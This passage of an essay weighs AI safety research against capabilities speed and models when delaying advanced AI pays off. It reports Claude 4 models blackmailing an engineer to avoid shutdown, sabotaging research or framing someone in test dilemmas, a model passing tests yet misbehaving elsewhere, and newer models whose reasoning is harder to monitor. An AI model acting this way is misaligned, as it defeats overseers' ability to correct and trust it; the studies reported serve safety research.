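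For example, suppose an unfriendly AI takes 10,000 researcher-years of work that can be split among any number of people, while a friendly one takes 20 insights that have to come in order, one a year, however many people work on them. With 500 people working on capabilities, both are ready in 20 years. If a richer economy doubles the staff of both fields, the unfriendly AI is ready in 10 years, when safety researchers have only 10 of their 20 insights.

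Yudkowsky would have preferred unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035. He was asking whether a well-meaning person should take or avoid a chance to raise economic growth when one came along. He thought campaigning against growth would be a poor use of effort.

Christiano replied in the comments that the argument needed a long list of claims to be true at once. He didn't see how anyone could give any of them more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance of all of them together below 1%. Even if they were all true, he added, the harm from growth would be quite small. Yudkowsky answered that people can make almost any event, including the moon landing, look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. He put the odds that friendly AI involves problems of this serial kind between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. He admitted that this was the main weak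 point, but thought the case for the opposite view, that safety work is easier to divide among researchers than capabilities work, was even weaker.

If five independent claims each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 3%. If each has a 75% chance, it is 24%. So the two men's disagreement about each step makes a large difference to the chance that every step is true. Christiano's second point is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the odds given to each step.

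Other commenters disputed the serial claim itself. One argued that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks serial, and that mathematicians have explored new areas quite quickly as a result. Another pointed out that chip research already had plenty of money, so extra funding would speed it up less than a poorly funded field like AI safety. In an economic downturn, people might also take more risks with technology and have less patience with anyone who urges caution.

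Shulman and Sandberg's explanation for why good algorithms come slowly is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's argument. If they are right, capabilities research is serial too, and extra researchers would speed up both fields less than Yudkowsky feared.

The answer depends a lot on how research gets faster. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a response to Yudkowsky's post, restates his argument as the claim that safety work falls behind in a faster-paced economy because it is harder to divide among researchers. That follows if the pace increases because more people are hired. But if each researcher thinks and works twice as fast, a chain of 20 insights takes half as long. Nobody could speed researchers up this way in 2013, but AI may be starting to.

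### Does safety research need advanced AI to study?

If researchers can't learn much about making AI safe until they have powerful AI to study, extra years before it arrives do little to improve safety. Altman and Ord have both made versions of this point, and Bostrom goes further by assuming a burst of safety progress once AGI exists.

The best recent test of the idea comes from Anthropic. When it trained its Claude 4 models in 2025, its researchers found that the models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use as blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces most of this behaviour to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations with users. That had been enough for chatbots but not for agents that use tools and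 act on their own.

Their first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas. This helped surprisingly little. The examples worked much better when the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. The best results came from an even less direct method, in which a user faces a dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule for a reasonable purpose, and the assistant gives advice.

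| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The rates are averages over three tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. In another experiment, training on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a smaller model on such documents, and the benefit lasted through subsequent reinforcement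 learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

These results partly support the view that safety research needs capable AI. Nobody could have tested how a model behaves as an agent before models could act as agents. Claude also did much of the work, writing the users' dilemmas, drafting the advice and rewriting it to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, the model trained on the advice misbehaved 19% of the time. A much weaker model probably couldn't have done the rewriting well.

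But the experiments used two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and did not need the newest ones. The older models even had an advantage, because they had finished their basic training before Anthropic published the dilemmas and so could not have learned about the test from the publication. A laboratory that had stopped training larger models in late 2025 could still have run all these experiments. The results are therefore a reason to have capable models for safety research, but they give little reason to hurry to build the next ones.

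Claude 4 came out in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail test, came out six months later. This progress was much faster than Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. The researchers built on each discovery in turn, but they could also try many sets of training examples in parallel, which they describe as one of the most important parts of the work. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he had a different problem in mind, and Kutasov and colleagues themselves write that nobody has yet worked out how to align superintelligent AI.

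A low score can also overstate progress. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, the model's blackmail rate fell close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that their tests could miss some harmful behaviour.

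By December 2026 Anthropic's researchers sounded less hopeful about how far such training carries over. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May experiments are still progress, because advice to users is very different from the situations in the test, but they don't show that Anthropic can do the same for faults it hasn't found.

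Lindsey's main subject was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. His team had mostly worked on a long-term plan to break networks into parts and explain fully how the parts produce behaviour. This proved difficult, and the team now spends more of its time on work likely to help within 18 months. It is having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools to help monitor its models, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how that team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well, using experiments to measure progress.

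The original plan was close to the slow, cumulative research that Yudkowsky thought safety needed. Two teams decided to put less into it, but that doesn't show that he was wrong about the need, because people also give up necessary work when they expect to run out of time. The change is probably right if human-level AI arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2050, the field will have put off some work that could have used all of those years.

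More powerful models give safety researchers more to study, but they also create new problems, and Lindsey describes a way they can undo safety progress. Developers catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So some of the 50 units of safety research in the example might no longer work by the time human-level AI arrives.

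### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

Safety research can bring human-level AI closer. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Christiano helped develop it as a safety technique, and it later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of users. Interpretability could have a similar effect if researchers learn how to build a better network by understanding an existing one. Even a tool that only catches misbehaviour lets a laboratory trust its agents with more work, including capabilities research.

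Whether such a result does more good than harm depends on how much it shortens the time until human-level AI. Suppose it speeds up capabilities research by 1%, and other people would have found it two years later anyway. It then brings human-level AI about a week closer. If 1,000 people work on safety, the field loses about 19 researcher-years of work it would have done in that week. A result that took five people two years, or 10 researcher-years, would need to be about twice as valuable as typical safety work to make up for this. If it sped up capabilities research by only 0.1%, the loss would be about two researcher-years, and nearly any useful result would outweigh it.

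Yudkowsky was reluctant to publish his ideas for raising a country's growth, even though he thought they were very unlikely to have any effect. One commenter on his post mocked the idea that well-meaning people should keep quiet until the world was safe. Another suspected him of status quo bias and asked whether he would try to slow growth if it were two percentage points higher. A similar question is a good test for safety researchers. Someone who would hold back a result because it speeds up capabilities by 1% should ask whether they would also give up 10 researcher-years of safety work to slow capabilities by half a percent.

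Secrecy has a downside for safety too. Kutasov and colleagues published their methods partly in the hope that competitors would use them. A laboratory that wants to sell AI agents benefits commercially if those agents stop blackmailing people, so the methods may well help capabilities a little. But a competitor that trains its agents badly could cause a catastrophe for everyone, so it is hard to believe that keeping the methods secret would have been safer.

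Researchers can also choose problems whose solutions are less useful to capabilities researchers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared giving an AI the right goals with keeping its goals stable while it improves itself. One reason the commenter gave for working on the first was that it would be less useful to anyone building an unfriendly AI. The same reasoning now favours tests for deception over a general method for making agents more reliable, if both would reduce risk by about the same amount.

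### How much AI is speeding up research

AI may now be changing the speed of research more than any publication does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a doubling in speed on well-specified tasks, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also looked at results for unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys.

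The estimate of two is quite uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be read in more than one way. Still, the result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

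If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) works out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on its report.

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, since models also improve when developers train them with more computing power. To double overall progress without more chips, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before.
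2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by now may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. Cotra compares a speed-up of this size to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside. This differs from hiring nine colleagues for each researcher, because the colleagues would get in one another's way. If the comparison is right, AI can help with serial research, which weakens Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting safety to fall behind.

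METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. METR was confident that the computing power used to train models didn't explain the speed-up, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power used for experiments. If AI lets researchers think of more experiments, Anthropic has good reason to buy more chips to run them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

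The disagreement matters for safety research. Suppose software is improving 2.5 times as fast as before. By this formula, AI would have to multiply research labour by 5.3 to produce that speedup without more computing power. If labour and computing power grew together, each would need to grow only 2.5-fold. Now consider a safety team that follows the same formula and gets the same help from AI, but no extra chips. If the speedup came from AI alone, the team would also work 2.5 times as fast. If it came from equal growth in labour and computing power, the team would work only about 1.7 times as fast and would fall behind. Theorists need few experiments, so they would lose less without new chips.

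### Does safety research get as much help from AI?

The calculation assumes that AI agents are as useful to safety researchers as to capabilities researchers, which may be false. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. But the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. An average for AI research is therefore weak evidence of how well agents find hidden faults in another model.

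Agents do best when they can check their work against a clear result. Capabilities researchers usually have a score to improve, such as the share of mathematics problems that a model solves, but safety researchers often can't trust their scores. An agent told to reduce Claude's blackmail rate could have stopped after training the model directly on similar dilemmas, because that brought the rate close to zero. The model still behaved badly elsewhere, which researchers found only because they ran separate tests and understood why those tests mattered. A laboratory may also have to rely on agents whose honesty it is trying to establish.

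But agents can do much of the work in safety research. Claude wrote tens of thousands of test dilemmas for Kutasov and colleagues, and a language model checked that none of the example answers gave in to temptation. Agents can also try many versions of an experiment, search long records for signs of misbehaviour and build monitoring tools. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration*, says that an automated AI researcher, which the company hopes to have by March 2028, could work on alignment as well as capabilities. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and those may be the hardest parts of safety research to hand over.

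METR's estimate measures how fast models improve, and OpenAI's task-completion rates measure whether agents finish research tasks, so neither measures the speed of safety research. The six months between Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 give a rough measure, but only for one kind of misbehaviour and with no earlier case for comparison. A better study would compare how long safety teams take, with and without AI agents, to find and fix faults that other researchers have planted in a model. It would then test the repaired model in situations the teams have never seen.

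Even without that measurement, a laboratory can affect the ratio by giving safety researchers a fixed share of any new chips, or by letting them use each new model for several weeks before capabilities researchers get it. If capabilities research is going twice as fast as before and a safety team only 1.5 times as fast, the safety team needs a third more output to keep up, which extra chips or a head start can provide.

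## When should safety take priority over speed?

Even if a laboratory's safety team keeps pace with its capabilities researchers, the laboratory must decide when a system is safe enough to build. Each year of waiting gives the safety team more time but adds a year of background risk. Funders face a related choice between paying for safety research and paying for faster research on algorithms.

Simple arithmetic can show how high transition risk must be for waiting to be the better choice, and how likely early arrival must be for safety research to come first. The arithmetic is only an illustration, and any input without a named source is made up.

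### What a year of delay costs

Delay can seem to cause extremely large losses. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered a civilisation advanced enough to settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly ten trillion stars, and he supposed that each could support about ten billion people. On these assumptions, each second of delay in settling them means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

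Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety well ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses all or nearly all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. This holds for any view that adds up welfare across people and doesn't discount the future much, but speed matters more on the person-affecting view.

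Bostrom's figure of ten million years weighs risk only against lost time. A civilisation also has to survive the wait, so the figure should not be read as a recommended delay. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, cutting transition risk by one percentage point justifies a wait of only about ten years. On the impersonal view, almost all the harm from delay therefore comes from background risk, and lost time can be left out of the calculation.

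### The level of risk at which waiting stops paying

Let δ be the background risk per year, P the transition risk, and k the rate at which safety research reduces P. If P starts at P₀, it is P₀e^(−kt) after t years. The chance that humanity survives the wait and then gets through the transition is:

e^(−δt) × (1 − P)

Waiting longer raises the chance of a good transition by kP a year. It also costs δ(1 − P) a year, because a disaster during the wait destroys a future that had a 1 − P chance of going well. The gain and the cost are equal when:

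P = δ/(δ + k)

While P is above this level, it pays to wait. Once P is below it, further waiting adds more risk than it removes.

Suppose P starts at 20%, k is 10% a year and δ is 0.1%. The first year of waiting removes almost two percentage points of transition risk and adds less than a tenth of a point of background risk. The threshold is about 1%, which P reaches after 30 years. If δ is 1% instead, the threshold is about 9% and the best wait is 8 years. The table shows some other cases. With no wait, the chance of a good outcome is 80% in all of them.

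| Safety progress a year (k) | Background risk a year (δ) | Threshold for P | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 72 years | 89% |
| 2% | 1% | 33% | None | 80% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9 years | 99% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0% | 5 years | 94% |

Faster safety progress can justify either a longer or a shorter wait. Very productive research finishes the necessary work early, while research that achieves almost nothing isn't worth waiting for. Most of the benefit also comes in the first years. In the 30-year case, the chance of a good outcome rises from 80% to 92% in the first ten years, but only from 95% to 96% in the last ten.

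In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) traces this trade-off to Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy superintelligent AI. Binder's example also used a 0.1% background risk and safety progress of 10% a year, which gave a threshold of about 1%.

Binder noticed that δ is higher for anyone who cares mainly about their own survival. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its δ at 1%, so it would launch its AI once P fell to 9%, long before humanity as a whole should want it to. Binder therefore worried that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger, because if the technique cut P from 15% to 5%, the government might launch the AI at once.

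In the model, though, the government would still have launched without the technique, about five years later and at a risk of 9%. The technique does harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the launch during those five years.

Published estimates of transition risk are well above 1%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists several: 75% from the AI Futures Project for a takeoff at full speed, 25% by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5–10% from surveys of AI researchers. With a background risk of 0.1% and safety progress of 10% a year, someone who accepts any of these figures should want to wait. With a background risk of 1%, the threshold above which waiting is better falls inside the surveys' range, and a researcher who put transition risk at 5% should want to go ahead.

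The later human-level AI becomes possible, the less of the wait has to be deliberate. In the 30-year case, which starts at the end of 2026, if human-level AI becomes possible only at the end of 2050, safety research will have cut the risk from 20% to about 1.8%, and six more years of deliberate delay would bring it to the threshold. If human-level AI becomes possible at the end of 2028, the risk will still be about 16%, and reaching the threshold would take 28 years of deliberate delay, which would be far harder to sustain. This assumes that safety research makes equally good progress before human-level AI exists, which Ord and Altman have both given reasons to doubt.

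### How large is the background risk?

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) roughly estimated both sides of the trade-off. McAleese guessed that superintelligent AI arriving in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would cut that chance by about one percentage point.

Using estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese put the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and asteroids at about 0.003% for each year of waiting. A year of safety research would reduce risk by about 300 times as much. If these were the only risks of waiting, the world could wait 1,000 years without much danger.

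However, the biggest risks apart from AI come from other new technologies. Ord's estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human origin and 1 in 50 for other dangers of human origin. Together they total about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concluded that if these risks are greater than the risk from AI, or are growing, an earlier arrival might reduce total risk, because a well-behaved superintelligent AI could help control the other technologies.

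The case for delay is stronger than this comparison suggests. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while McAleese estimates that a year of safety research reduces AI risk by one point. Speeding up would be better only if the other risks were concentrated in a short period. Suppose a new technology will bring an immediate 8% chance of catastrophe ten years from now, and only advanced AI can prevent it. Bringing AI forward from year 11 to year 9 would avoid those 8 points of risk and give up only 2 points of safety progress, but bringing it forward from year 30 would give up 21. So even then, speeding up makes sense only if AI would otherwise arrive soon after the other technology.

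McAleese preferred to slow down other dangerous technologies along with AI, so that the world would not have to face them first. That would take a great deal of coordination.

### When the benefit is faster growth

A government may care less about distant galaxies than about living standards over the next few decades. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for economic growth. In its first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk each year of killing everyone, and society chooses how long to run the AI.

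The rule is to stop running the AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10/1, or 10. Jones put the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Society should therefore run the AI until the ratio reaches 10.

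How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so total welfare can never exceed a fixed limit.

| γ | Time the AI runs | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
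| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

The results also depend heavily on the yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

His second model comes closer to describing a transition risk, because society either adopts AI and takes the whole risk at once or never adopts it. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

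| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth little more than fast growth, because welfare is already near its ceiling. An extra century of life does not lose value the way extra consumption does, so a society that expects AI to double life expectancy should accept a far higher risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to future generations cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

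These figures are high partly because they come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could get the same medical advances by waiting ten years, those advances would be a reason to build AI eventually, but a much weaker reason to build it this year. Jones says it may be best to delay while safety work can still lower the risk, and to apply his calculations once it can't.

His figures and the δ/(δ + k) rule therefore apply to different questions. A 6% transition risk may be too low to justify more waiting, yet still too high for a society that would gain only faster growth.

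Growiec and Prettner reached similar conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026). With the risk aversion they consider realistic, a planner acting for humanity might forgo AI that could replace all human labour rather than accept an extinction risk that can't be eliminated. This result reversed only when they assumed that welfare has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a very large amount to reduce the risk.

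Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include economic growth without AI and pauses that make AI safer. In Jones's model, the economy stops growing once the AI is stopped, which overstates the benefit of AI. When Houlden let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, the optimal length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15 in one case, and to zero in another.

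He then tested a six-month pause that cut the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only if extra consumption lost value slowly and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the pause lowered the risk to 0.9%. The gains reached about 3.3% of the value of the future, while the losses were around 0.4%.

Houlden also looked for the best length of pause and at first found few cases where pausing was worthwhile. In August 2025 he reported an error in that part of his code, and the corrected version showed worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

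### How likely does early arrival have to be?

Most funders can't control when human-level AI arrives, but they can choose which research to fund. Let *p* be the probability that it arrives early. A unit of safety research gains *a* if arrival is early and *a′* if it is late. A unit of faster algorithm research gains *b* if arrival is late, because good algorithms found early might make takeoff gentler, but loses *c* if arrival is early, because it takes time away from safety research.

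The expected value of safety research is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*a′*, and that of algorithm research is (1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*. Safety research is worth more when:

*p* > (*b* − *a′*) / (*a* + *c* + *b* − *a′*)

If *b* is no greater than *a′*, safety research should take priority no matter how unlikely AI is to arrive early, because algorithm research has no advantage even if AI arrives late.

For example, if *a* is 3, *a′* is 1, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, the threshold is 20%. Ord's odds of AI transforming the world within five years are also 20%, and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% for the period before 2028 is well above the threshold. Someone who gave early arrival a 10% chance should fund algorithm research, which would be worth 1.7 units, compared with 1.2 for safety.

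| Input | Starting value | Threshold if the input halves | Threshold if the input doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: safety research, early arrival | 3 | 29% | 13% |
| *a′*: safety research, late arrival | 1 | 27% | Safety first at any *p* |
| *b*: algorithm research, late arrival | 2 | Safety first at any *p* | 43% |
| *c*: cost of algorithm research, early arrival | 1 | 22% | 17% |

The threshold is most sensitive to *b*, which is also the least certain input. It depends on Shulman and Sandberg's argument, which is open to serious doubt.

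Suppose that faster algorithm research gains 2 units in the late case if their argument is right, but loses 1 unit if it is wrong. A funder who is only 50% confident in the argument should value *b* at 0.5, which is below *a′*, so safety comes first at any *p*. Only a funder who is more than two-thirds confident should ever put algorithm research first. At 80% confidence, *b* is 1.4 and the threshold is 9%, so even someone with Ord's odds should choose safety.

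Safety research can take priority without getting all the money. With a 35% chance of early arrival and the original payoffs, a unit of safety research is worth 1.70 and a unit of algorithm research is worth 0.95. If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's models, safety research could grow by about 80% before another unit of it was worth only as much as another unit of algorithm research.

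The thresholds for waiting and for funding can also lead to different conclusions. Someone who puts transition risk at 20% but the chance of early arrival at 5% might reasonably want faster algorithm research now and a long delay later, before anyone builds the final system. This combination would make sense only if there were good reason to expect the delay to happen.

### When nobody knows how productive safety research is

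The waiting rule needs a value for *k*, but as Gan points out, no one has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

This affects how long to wait more than whether to wait. Waiting is initially worthwhile as long as *k* is greater than δ(1 − P)/P. With a transition risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.1%, that threshold is 0.4% a year, which even a pessimist about safety research could accept. But the best wait is 72 years if *k* is 2% and 9 years if *k* is 50%.

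*k* could also be negative, because transition risk may rise during a delay that lets spare hardware build up or careless competitors catch up with careful ones. Waiting then makes things worse on both counts, and the formula no longer gives a threshold that waiting can reach.

Gan studies a shorter wait, a pause during an 18-month takeoff, and measures the value of an extra month as *mA* − *w*. *A* is the total danger still ahead, *m* is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model running for that month. At the start of takeoff, *mA* is about 50 times *w*. By month 16, a pause increases the total danger because the current model is already dangerous and new research can prevent little of what remains.

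Gan did not measure *m* but set it so that a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project judged that outcome plausible if outside assessors limited each company's risk. Treating the result as evidence that safety research is productive would therefore be circular. Still, if research were only a tenth as productive as the model assumes, the first month of a pause would remove about five times as much risk as it added.

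Not knowing *k* also limits what a regulator can promise. Gan considers a government that wants to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling without delaying AI by more than a year. In Gan's scenario, no policy can meet both goals if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes.

The best time to pause depends on whether early safety work stays useful. If it does, Gan finds that the best time is the start of takeoff. If research becomes three times as productive with stronger models and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time is just after month 9. Even then, waiting until month 9 lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%, so a laboratory unsure of the best time loses little by pausing early.

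### When background risk rises

The best wait is 30 years if background risk stays at 0.1% a year. If the risk instead grows from that level by 10% a year, perhaps because engineered pandemics become easier to cause, the best wait falls to 15 years. By then background risk is almost 0.5% a year, and the world should accept a transition risk of about 4%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that halting technological progress isn't safe if any risky technology already exists. Faster progress can bring protective technologies sooner and make societies rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

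This is a stronger argument for economic growth than for rushing AI. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) considered progress that speeds up every sector equally, and made an exception for cases where the speed-up itself adds to the risk. Bringing AI forward while vaccines and safety research continue at their old pace could well be such a case.

### When a mistake can't be undone

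If extinction and permanent collapse are what matter, only disasters from which humanity never recovers should count in full towards δ. People often use the chance of a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic as δ, which overcounts because most such disasters would leave survivors who could rebuild.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a global disaster, and one such disaster in ten is permanent. Then δ should be 0.1% rather than 1%, which lowers the threshold from 9% to 1% and lengthens the best wait from 8 years to 30. This correction goes too far if survivors would handle AI worse than we would. McAleese notes that a war could damage international cooperation and push countries into developing AI recklessly.

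In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that taking their view would lower the acceptable level of risk in his models.

### The value of keeping the choice open

Delaying a launch keeps the choice open, whereas a laboratory may be unable to reverse a launch once it happens. Waiting therefore has extra value, which economists call option value, whenever people expect to learn something useful in the meantime.

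Suppose transition risk is 20% and background risk is 1% a year. Suppose also that safety research has a 50% chance of cutting transition risk by 20% a year and a 50% chance of doing nothing, and that one more year of research will show which.

| Plan | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 80.0% |
| Fix the best launch date in advance (4.2 years from now) | 82.2% |
| Wait a year, then decide | 83.9% |

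Under the flexible plan, the world launches after a year if the research does nothing and waits about six more years if the research works. This plan gains 1.7 points over the best fixed date because the world can choose when to launch after seeing the research results.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study the same problem from a regulator's perspective. In their model, a company learns about a technology by scaling it up and by waiting, but can't scale it back down. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale the technology in each period and changes as new evidence arrives. The regulator doesn't need to know how the company learns or how much it stands to gain. Because the model has only one company, the result may not carry over to a race between companies.

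How quickly society should adopt a risky technology depends partly on how it learns about the risks. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, contrasts two results from economics. Acemoglu and Lensman found that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks as time passes. Gans found that adoption should generally be faster when society learns by using the technology. AI probably involves both kinds of learning. Outsiders may discover faults in a model only after its release, but some harms take years to show up however many people use it.

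Gan also tested what a regulator loses by fixing what share of computing power goes to each use before knowing how safety research works. The loss was small unless safety research also sped up capabilities. So flexibility may be worth less than in the example above, where safety research either works well or not at all.

The option to launch later is worth something only if people can still use it. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, which a permanent ban on advanced AI might do. In the example, waiting a year raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 83.9%. If we count a permanent pause as a failure, launching now is better when the chance of one exceeds about 5%. The value of a pause therefore depends partly on the rule for ending it. Ord's moratorium protects better against launching too soon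 than a pause that ends by default, but it also makes a permanent halt more likely.

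## How long should people alive today want to wait?

A long halt looks worse to someone who hopes that advanced AI will cure the disease they are dying of. On the impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is background risk. Every ordinary death during the wait also matters on the person-affecting view, and about 170,000 people die every day.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from February 2026, Bostrom examines how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thinks building it is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses surgery will die of the disease, while someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe. The patient might still benefit from waiting for a better surgeon. Bostrom had noticed long before that this view favours speed, and the point appears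 in *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book.

He adopts the person-affecting view to see what it implies, without claiming that it is correct. He leaves the impersonal view for later work and says that his models don't support any policy by themselves.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 years if it led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, people's expected remaining life after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

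More generally, launching now is better than never launching if:

x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40), and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If life became twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives without improving their quality of life, the limit would be 33%.

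Even when the risk is below the limit, waiting can be better than launching now. Suppose the risk is 90% today and one more year of safety research would halve it. Launching now would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 140, but launching a year from now would raise it to about 750.

### Adding safety progress

Bostrom's second model lets people choose the launch date. If they launch after *t* years, their expected remaining years of life are:

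(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P₀e^(−rt))/m₁

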